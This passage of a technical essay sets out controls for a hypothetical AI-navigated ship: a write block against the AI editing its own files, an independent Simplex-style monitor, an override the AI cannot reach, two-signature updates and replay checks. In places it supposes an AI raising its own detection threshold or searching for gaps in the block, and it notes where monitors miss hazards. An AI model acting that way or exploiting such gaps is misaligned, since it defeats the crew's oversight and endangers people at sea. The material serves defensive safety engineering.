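The block should not stop the AI after every forbidden request. A refused write changes nothing, and many such requests would probably be ordinary programming errors, such as an attempt to save a temporary file in the wrong folder. If each one forced the ship into a fallback state, a trivial bug could stop it in the middle of a traffic lane. Repeated attempts by different routes are a stronger reason to stop the AI, because they suggest that it is searching for a gap.

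The choice in the third row is harder. The program in memory passed its checks at start-up and is probably still sound, but if an intruder altered the stored file, they may also have reached the running program. With an officer on the bridge, the owner can take the cautious option and require manual steering until someone finds the cause.

### The independent monitor

A protected AI can still give a dangerous command, either because its approved version had a fault or because something changed it in a way nobody foresaw. An independent monitor deals with both cases because it checks the commands themselves, regardless of what caused them.

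The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the basis for such a monitor in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His design, known as the Simplex architecture, switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw 2008).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list. A small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item, and then checks the order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. The check also takes little computation. Confirming that 1,000 items are in order takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program, a bubble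 sort, may need 499,500 to sort them.

A ship's heading has no single correct answer to check, so Sha uses a different test for controllers. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside the range in which it remains stable, and accepts the complex controller's other commands. In his practical example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

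The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree on common standards for European space projects through a body called ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement, called a "safety cage". The cage is a set of rules that trigger an intervention while there is still time to avoid a catastrophe. The intervention can prevent a change (an "inhibition") or force one (an "action"). The handbook advises designers to build the cage from conventional software and hardware ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"). A second learned model could share the faults of the first and add new ones.

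In one of its examples, a spacecraft approaching another object uses a learned model to estimate the distance from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predicted motion with measurements, calculates the range in which the true distance should lie. If the model's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can rely on its other sensors alone or move away.

### A passing-distance limit

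On the hypothetical cargo ship, the AI plans to pass other vessels at 1 nautical mile or more. The monitor could use a limit of 0.5 nautical miles, which leaves room for ordinary errors in prediction. The monitor needs only the position, course and speed of each vessel.

The ship is heading north at 15 knots. Another vessel is 3 miles to the east and 5 miles to the north, heading west at 10 knots. Seen from the ship, the vessel therefore moves west at 10 knots and south at 15. If neither changes course or speed, the closest distance between them will be

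|3 × (−15) − 5 × (−10)| / √(10² + 15²) = 5/18.03 ≈ 0.28 miles,

and they will reach it in about 19 minutes. The monitor repeats the calculation for each heading that the AI proposes.

| Proposed turn to starboard | Predicted passing distance | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 miles | Reject |
| 3° | 0.49 miles | Reject |
| 5° | 0.62 miles | Accept |
| 15° | 1.29 miles | Accept |

The monitor blocks only the worst commands. A sound planner would choose something like the 15-degree turn. A planner that had come to put too much weight on saving fuel might choose 3 degrees, which the monitor would reject, or 5 degrees, which it would accept even though the ship would then pass closer than its approved plan allows.

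Inhibiting the 3-degree turn is not enough, because the ship would then stay on an even worse course. The monitor needs an action of its own, such as a 30-degree turn to starboard. By the same geometry, that turn still keeps the vessels half a mile apart if the ship is on the new heading by the 17th minute. If the ship needs two minutes to turn, it must start by the 15th minute. To give the officer three minutes to respond first, the alarm must sound by the 12th, when the vessels are 2.2 miles apart. An officer would normally want to act much earlier, and with the bridge empty, the alarm would also have to sound early enough for the officer to walk from the cabin.

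Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify in such a design, and the example gives each a concrete meaning:

- Protection: faults in the AI cannot corrupt the monitor or its half-mile limit.
- Timeliness: the monitor finishes its calculation and acts before the last safe moment to turn.
- Fault tolerance: the monitor and the fallback turn still work in spite of every fault the designers have assumed.

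He and his colleagues also proposed building the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults could not affect it. ECSS is less demanding for its second-highest class of critical software, and suggests that the AI and the cage share as little power supply, memory and data connection as possible. The monitor also has to meet a higher standard than the AI. If other software compensates for a learned model's errors, ECSS's classification allows the model to perform a function whose failure could be catastrophic, but it puts the other software in the most critical class.

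Some industries routinely separate systems in this way. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. The MASS Code comes close in its chapter on stability, where IMO recommends that an independent function or a person be able to supervise the stability control system continuously and detect its failures. The Code's chapter on navigation has no equivalent provision, so a designer who wants an automatic monitor for collision avoidance has to justify it through the risk assessment.

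Ships are in some ways a difficult case for this design. The Boeing 777 could fall back on a trusted older controller, but no simple controller has a comparable record of avoiding collisions. A fixed turn to starboard will do when only one other vessel is in sight. In the Singapore Strait, the same turn might bring the ship too close to a third vessel, and IMO recommends that avoiding action not create another intolerable risk. The monitor could check its turn against every vessel nearby, then try other turns and speeds, but it would gradually become a second collision-avoidance system, with much of the complexity it was meant to control. In dense traffic, it is probably better for the monitor to raise an early alarm and leave the manoeuvre to a person.

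The monitor can also enforce the half-mile limit only for vessels it detects. If it takes its list of vessels from the AI's detector, it will miss every boat the detector misses. A direct radar feed avoids that dependence, but radar may also miss a small wooden boat because its echo is too weak.

### Override

Unlike a monitor, which intervenes automatically, an override lets a person take control. Under paragraph 16.5 of the MASS Code, the means of overriding a navigation system should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control" and immediate. This is the closest the Code comes to the design rule for the block, though it applies to steering rather than stored files.

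A button on the AI's own screen may not meet that recommendation. Pressing it sends a request to the AI's program, which then has to release the rudder, so the override fails if the program has frozen or changed. A switch that physically disconnects the AI from the autopilot still works in those cases. For the same reason, the switch should not depend on the AI's power supply or network.

The override must also work on the monitor. A ship berthing at Kobe passes other vessels at far less than half a mile, and a monitor that forced it to turn away would be dangerous. The officer must be able to select a harbour limit or switch the monitor off. The AI must not have access to that control, because an AI that could select harbour mode in the open sea could in effect relax its own limit.

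### When the block disables navigation

Every check in the start-up sequence can also fail when nothing is wrong with the AI. A 500-megabyte model contains 4 billion bits, and changing any one of them changes the file's hash. A model with one flipped bit might still steer perfectly well, but the check cannot distinguish harmless damage from a rewritten detector, so the ship does not load it. A wrong clock could also prevent loading if the ship relies on a certificate with an expiry date. At sea, either fault could leave the ship without its navigation system when it is needed.

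Security engineers treat recovery as part of the protection. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), from the US standards institute NIST, covers mechanisms for protecting a computer against unauthorised changes, detecting those that occur and recovering from attacks. The guidelines concern firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, but the same three tasks apply to a ship's model files. *Signed Recovery* describes how one type of firmware restores itself from a signed copy so that corruption does not permanently disable the machine.

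The simplest remedy for a damaged file is a second approved copy on separate storage. Suppose a file fails its check at one start in 2,000, and a fleet of 50 ships restarts each system 20 times a year. With one copy, the fleet can expect a failure every two years. If two copies fail independently, both will fail at the same start about once in 4,000 years. But if 1% of failures have a cause that damages both copies, such as a faulty installation, the interval falls to about 200 years. NASA's principles forbid engineers to modify the main and backup memories at the same time, or to modify the second before confirming that the change works in the first.

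NASA also recommends that software detect accidental changes to its memory and return to a known safe state. It reports cases aboard the International Space Station in which a memory checksum detected incorrect data loads, allowing the system to isolate them and recover safely. Error-correcting memory can repair many single flipped bits before they cause a check to fail.

IMO recommends that a ship remain under control, or enter a fallback state, during a fire in any single compartment directly linked to its control. Keeping two copies in the same cabinet would do little to meet that recommendation. When one copy fails, the crew should receive an alert even though the ship is still navigating normally, because the next failure could leave the ship without a working copy.

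A second copy can replace a damaged one, but it has the same design faults. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo summarises Sha's view that reliability comes from a simple and dependable core, not from diversity among components. For a ship, that core could be a conventional autopilot that holds a heading, together with a person who can steer. If the check stops the model from loading, an officer on the bridge can then take over, and so has no reason to bypass the check. On a ship without crew, the remaining program must be able to hold the ship in a fallback state without the model.

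False alarms from the monitor need a different remedy. If rain produces a false echo half a mile ahead, an automatic turn could put the ship in the path of a real vessel. The monitor could wait to act until the echo has appeared in three successive radar sweeps, which takes 7.5 seconds at 2.5 seconds a sweep. If false echoes appeared independently in one sweep out of 100, three in a row would occur once in a million. But rain tends to stay in place between sweeps, so the real improvement would be much smaller, and the designer has to measure it in bad weather.

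ECSS warns that switching from the AI to its backup can take a system through unsafe states. For example, a monitor that halved the ship's speed and ordered a turn at the same moment would weaken the turn, because the force on a rudder grows with the square of the speed of the water flowing past it. At half that speed, only about a quarter of the force remains. Trials therefore have to include the switch between controllers, with the rudder already over and another vessel close by when the switch begins.

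## Making authorised changes and checking that nothing else has changed

The collision-avoidance system is blocked from raising its own detection threshold, so people have to correct the false warnings it gives in storms. They need a procedure for installing only tested versions on the ship and checking afterwards that nothing else has changed.

### Who decides at each step

Maritime rules do not lay down the whole sequence. IMO wants a company's safety management system, its written procedures for running ships safely, to take account of the complexity of software, so that is a natural place to name the people who decide. For the storm update, one workable division would be this:

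| Step | Who decides | What they need before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Record the need | The shipping company's technical manager | Event reports and recordings from the three storms |
| Retrain ashore | The supplier's development lead | Labelled recordings, with some kept out of training |
| Analyse the effect | The supplier and the company's safety manager | A list of every function that the new model could affect |
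| Compare old and new versions | Testers who did not train the model | Results within limits that they set beforehand |
| Approve | The classification society or the Administration | The test report, the revised risk assessment and the exact version |
| Sign | One person at the supplier and one at the company | Two separate checks that this is the approved file |
| Isolate and install | The master | A safe berth and someone ready to steer by hand |
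| End the trial without control | The company, with the society's agreement | A review of every encounter in which the versions disagreed |
| Return to the old version | The master, at any time | A working copy on board |

### From a complaint to a tested model

The company starts with evidence from the ship. Bureau Veritas recommends that the report on such an event give its cause, the subsystems it affected and the corrections to make at the next maintenance. The deployer should then tell the provider about any incident that calls for a corrective update. The record of the refused write should go in the same file, because the system's proposal shows which echoes set off the warnings. The supplier's engineers should treat the proposal as evidence of a problem rather than as a design for the fix. In this example, the camera pictures show that some of those echoes came from wooden boats, so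 the engineers decide to retrain the detector and leave the threshold unchanged.

The engineers train on recordings from two of the storms and test on the third. They don't split all the recordings at random, because pictures taken a second apart are almost identical and the test would then contain near-copies of the training pictures. They also save the training data, program version, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) so that someone else can repeat the work and compare the result.

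A new detector can affect parts of the system that nobody changed. If it takes 1.4 seconds where the old one took 0.9, it still meets the 1.5-second limit in Bureau Veritas's sample log but leaves little margin when the computer is busy. The analysis should also establish whether the ODD will change. The company may want to keep the system on in heavier rain because the new detector works in it, but a wider ODD would need a new approval under Bureau Veritas's guidance. It is simpler to leave the ODD as it is and apply to widen it later, when there are results from service.

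Suppose the testers run both versions on 2,000 labelled encounters. The old version misses 40 vessels and the new one misses 30, so detection rises from 98% to 98.5%. But the new version finds 25 vessels that the old one missed, and misses 15 that the old one found. The versions differ on only these 40 encounters. If they were equally good, each of the 40 would be equally likely to favour either version, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. A difference of 10 is only 1.6 standard deviations, which is weak evidence of improvement.

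The testers should examine the 15 new misses more closely than the total. If 12 of them are wooden boats in clear weather, the testers should reject the update, because it would create a danger on ordinary days in exchange for removing a nuisance in storms.

They also have to test the whole system with people at the controls. In a sample validation report from Bureau Veritas, operators must be able to interrupt the system within one second, and the system must recover from a failure within two seconds. The slowest recovery in the report took 1.9 seconds, so a new version that took 0.2 seconds longer would fail, no matter how well it detected boats. IMO recommends that remote operators take part in validation under realistic conditions.

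### Approval and two signatures

The company then applies for approval to the classification society or the Administration, which also decides whether the change needs a survey. Under the MASS Code, the Administration may decide how much of the risk assessment to repeat. The approval should give the software's version number and hash, and the ships it covers. If it described the software only as "an improved detector", the supplier could send a later, untested build under the same approval.

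Ships accept any file with a valid signature, so a person who can sign alone can change every ship in the fleet. That person might sign the wrong build by mistake or give in to a manager who wants an early release, and an intruder would need to steal only one key. With two signers, the supplier's release engineer confirms that the file is the one the testers examined, and someone at the shipping company confirms that it is the one the society approved. Each calculates the hash on a separate computer, and the ship rejects a file that lacks either signature. Each key should require a physical action by a person every time it is used, so that an AI agent that helped to prepare the release cannot also authorise it.

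If an intruder had a 1% chance a year of stealing each key, and the thefts were independent, the chance of both being stolen in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. Keeping the keys on the same server would raise that chance to nearly 1%. A second signer who approves everything still makes theft harder but doesn't catch mistakes.

Requiring both signatures can delay a change. If each signer is out of reach 5% of the time, at least one is missing almost 10% of the time. Adding a third keyholder, perhaps at the classification society, and accepting any two signatures would cut that to about 0.7%. It would also raise the chance of losing two keys to about 3 in 10,000, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a fleet that may need a repair at short notice.

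### Installation and a trial without control

The master chooses the time, preferably with the ship alongside, so that nobody has to steer without the system during the installation. An officer disconnects the AI from the autopilot and confirms that manual steering works. The technician enables writing to the spare storage only, copies the new version there and disables writing again. Using the spare storage avoids replacing code while it is running, which NASA warns engineers against. The update program then reads the file back and compares its hash with the approved one.

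The old version keeps steering for, say, the next month. The new version runs on a separate processor with the same sensor data and records the headings it would have ordered, but it has no connection to the autopilot. Staff ashore review each encounter in which the two versions' headings differ by more than, for example, 5 degrees. This can reveal problems missing from the test recordings, such as a camera mounted slightly lower than those on the ships that supplied the recordings.

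If a ship has ten encounters a day and the trial records no failures in a month, that makes 300 encounters, and by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. Twenty ships would collect 6,000 encounters in the same time, which would lower that limit to one in 2,000. The trial also gives no evidence of how other vessels would respond to the new version, because that version never turns the ship. The new version therefore needs a further period of steering in open water while an officer watches closely.

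IMO has a comparable arrangement for ships still being approved. The Administration may issue a provisional certificate for a set period and area, and a ship under test should have extra safeguards. A company could propose similar limits for a major update.

The old version stays on board after an update, and the master can restore it with a control that the AI cannot operate. Engineers should test this before the ship sails, because the old version may be unable to read data saved by the new one. The ship should accept no other earlier version, so that an intruder cannot install an older one with a known fault.

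### An urgent repair at sea

Suppose the detector starts crashing in the middle of the Pacific whenever a nearby vessel sends a certain message. The master first decides whether the repair can wait. If an officer can keep lookout and steer, or the previous version doesn't have the fault, the ship can reach port without new software.

If a change can't wait, adjusting a number within a tested range is safer than sending new code. In NASA's example from the Mars Exploration Rover mission, controllers changed when the spacecraft would release its parachute after new data arrived on the density of the Martian atmosphere. They could do this late in the flight because the mission had prepared a plan and the tools for it. A supplier could likewise prepare a few emergency settings and test them before the ship leaves.

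New code still needs two signatures, a hash check, spare storage and a version to return to. The month of trial running has to be skipped, but the supplier can run all the tests in less time by using more computers. Replaying 500 two-minute encounters takes nearly 17 hours on one machine and 50 minutes on 20. The classification society could then approve the repair for one ship and one voyage, with an officer on the bridge throughout, and the company would complete the normal procedure at the next port. This works only if the company has agreed in advance who at the society will answer at night.

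NASA repaired the space probe Voyager 1 in this way from more than 15 billion miles away. The probe stopped sending readable data in November 2023, and a command in March 2024 brought back a readout of one computer's memory. *Interstellar Mission Update NASA Makes Progress Toward Understanding Voyager 1 Issue* (2024) explains that the team planned to compare it with a readout from before the fault to find differences in the code and variables. They found that a memory chip had failed. No free space was large enough for all the code it had held, so they divided the code, adjusted the pieces to work together and corrected every reference to their old location.

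NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how engineers moved one portion of the code on 18 April and waited for confirmation before moving the rest. A signal takes 22½ hours each way, so they didn't learn until 20 April that the change had worked. By 13 June the probe was doing normal science again, according to NASA JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

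Distance alone is therefore a poor reason to let a craft rewrite its own software. But Voyager had no traffic around it and could wait for months. A ship can wait for people to make a change only if it has a fallback state that keeps it safe in the meantime.

### Ferry accidents

Apparently no published marine accident report clearly traces a casualty to a software update or an altered parameter, though three ferry accidents come close.

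On 5 June 2021 the high-speed ferry Commodore was carrying 107 passengers up New York's East River when it lost control of the water jets in its port hull. According to *Software Flaw Led to Grounding of New York Passenger Ferry* (2022), from the US accident investigator NTSB, the control software had produced so many error messages that a memory card failed, disabling the display and primary control for that hull. The captain tried to reconnect the jets but never engaged the back-up control, and the ferry grounded less than two minutes after the alarm. *Grounding of Passenger Ferry Commodore* (NTSB, 2022) puts the damage at $2.5 million. The investigators attributed the failure to a flaw in the software, not to a change in it. A month after the grounding, the manufacturer told its customers to install a corrective update.

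No repair from ashore could have arrived in two minutes, so the crew's training on the back-up control mattered most. The block could cause the same kind of failure, because a program that records every refused write could also fill a card. This is another reason to keep the log on a separate device that can fail without affecting the steering.

Marine Link's *Vessel Control System Configuration Contributes to Ferry Accident, says USCG* (2025) reports that another New York ferry struck a pier while docking. The US Coast Guard raised concerns about how the ferry's control system was configured. The configuration may have been unsuitable from the start, so this is not evidence that a later change caused the accident.

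The 2024 grounding of the New Zealand ferry Aratere is the closest example of an authorised change contributing to an accident. Shortly after departure in June, a crew member pressed a button, expecting a 3-degree turn. The ship had already passed that waypoint, so the autopilot began a 34-degree turn towards the next one. Baird Maritime's *New Zealand accident investigators release updated report on 2024 ferry grounding* reports that the bridge team reacted quickly but could not regain steering because they did not know the procedures for the ship's new equipment. Even a thoroughly tested update could leave a crew in the same position, so they need a briefing and a revised manual beforehand, as the operators receive in Bureau Veritas's sample maintenance report.

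The lack of a clear case is only weakly reassuring, because few ships carry learned navigation models, and investigators can identify a changed parameter as the cause only if something on board recorded the change.

### Testing the block

IMO recommends verifying that the safeguards in a risk assessment are effective. If the block is one of those safeguards, the company should test it before the ship enters service and again after every update, with the ship alongside.

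Testers list every interface through which the AI can send anything, including its file access, its messages to other computers, the program that handles bounded values, the log device and the satellite link. They then try to change each protected part through each interface. With twelve interfaces and ten parts, that means 120 attempts, which a script can run in minutes. The test value should do no harm if the ship accepts it, such as a minimum passing distance of 1.01 miles instead of 1. A test passes only if the write fails, the file's hash stays the same, the log gains an entry, and the system keeps tracking vessels.

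A failed write does not necessarily show that the block works. If the test script misspells a file name, every attempt will fail even on a ship with no block, so testers should first run the script on an unprotected bench copy and confirm that the writes succeed. If the operating system refuses every attempt, the physical write protection remains untested, so a technician has to test it separately, using an account with full permissions.

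These tests cover only the routes on the list. People who did not design the system should look for others, such as a scheduled task that copies files into protected storage from a folder the AI can edit.

Between tests, a separate computer can compare the hash of every stored file with the approved list. It should also report missing and added files, because adding a script does not change any existing hash. Reading 5 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes 50 seconds, so a daily comparison is practical. With a monthly comparison, an unauthorised change would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average.

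The person who reviews the logs should match each opening of the write protection to an approved update. If a ship has had four updates and five openings in a year, someone has to explain the extra one. Missing entry numbers also need an explanation. A log with no refused writes is reassuring only if the logging works, which the reviewer can check by looking for the 120 entries that the supervised tests should have left.

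The MASS Code's minimum storage period of 30 days is too short for records of refusals and openings. IMO includes operational records in the annual survey where appropriate, but a surveyor who came in December could not examine an opening from March if its record had been deleted after 30 days. These records take up little space, so the company can keep them for the life of the system.

### Replaying 500 encounters

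Hashes check the stored files, but not what the running system does with them. To check that, engineers can run the system on 500 recorded encounters when they install a version, and save every output, including headings and confidence values. Later, they disconnect the AI from the autopilot and run it on the same recordings. If the system is frozen and deterministic, meaning that the same input and starting state always produce the same output, the results must be identical. A separate computer should store the expected outputs and make the comparison, so that the AI can't alter either.

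The comparison needs recordings that include the time, any random seed and the starting value of everything the system stores, such as the hull-fouling correction. Even the order of additions can matter, because computers round their results. A computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and a total of 101. Processors that split up a long sum may add its parts in a different order each time, so engineers need settings that fix the order. Without those settings, the comparison has to allow small differences, so it could miss a small change to the model.

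If all 500 results match, then by the rule of three, any change probably affects fewer than about 0.6% of encounters like the recorded ones. A change that altered one encounter in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of going undetected. The set should therefore include many of the encounters where an error would be most dangerous, and replay cannot replace the hash comparison.

When the hashes match but the outputs differ, the cause must lie outside the files on the list:

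| Where to look | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fault or an intruder altered the running copy | Save a copy of the memory, restart from the verified files and replay again |
| Settings | A bounded value has moved, or someone has replaced a driver that the list omits | Restore the original values and compare all installed software with the first replay |
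| Inputs | A recording is damaged, or the image clean-up works differently | Check the recordings' hashes and compare the pictures just before they enter the model |

Engineers should save the memory before a restart, because restarting erases the evidence. They can then compare the saved memory with a sound copy, as the Voyager team did. They can also run the same files and recordings on a reference computer ashore. If that computer gives the expected outputs, the fault is on the ship. An officer should steer until the engineers find the fault.

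### A changing world around an unchanged model

A ship can pass all these checks and still detect fewer vessels than it did a year ago. Replay cannot reveal this, because the 500 recordings stay the same while the traffic changes. If the files and outputs match but recent encounters have gone worse, the likely cause is drift in the surroundings or the sensors. People should respond to an unauthorised change by investigating and restoring the approved version, but a ship affected by drift is already running that version, so the company needs a new update.

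To measure drift, people label a sample of recent encounters and count how many vessels the model detected. Suppose it detected 98% when new and 95% in the latest sample. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.98 × 0.02/*n*) for *n* cases. With 1,000 cases it is 0.44 percentage points, so the 3-point fall is about 6.8 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With 50 cases the standard error is 2 points, and the same fall is only 1.5 standard errors.

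An alarm based on 50 cases would work badly. If it were set to go off at three or more misses, it would do so about 8% of the time for a model that still detected 98% of cases, but only 46% of the time for one that had fallen to 95%.

A large drop in detection of rarely encountered objects can also have little effect on the overall rate. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are wooden boats, and detection falls from 98% to 95% for those boats alone. The overall rate drops from 98% to 97.85%, a third of a standard error. Even if the model found only 80% of the wooden boats, the overall rate would drop to 97.1%, about two standard errors.

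The company should therefore count each type of encounter separately, although this means more false alarms. With 20 types, monthly checks and an alarm at two standard errors, chance alone would cause roughly five alarms a year. At three standard errors it would cause about one every three years, but the company would then need about 200 cases of one type for a 50% chance of noticing a fall from 98% to 95%. A ship that meets 50 wooden boats a year would take four years to collect that many cases, while twenty such ships running the same version would take about ten weeks.

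In these samples, vessels that broadcast their position are easy to label, but small wooden boats seldom do. A reviewer who has only the ship's own pictures will miss any boat that the camera failed to show. One solution is to hire a boat, put a position recorder on it and have it pass the ship at known distances. Forty passes a day for five days would give 200 cases with known answers, though all would be in that week's weather.
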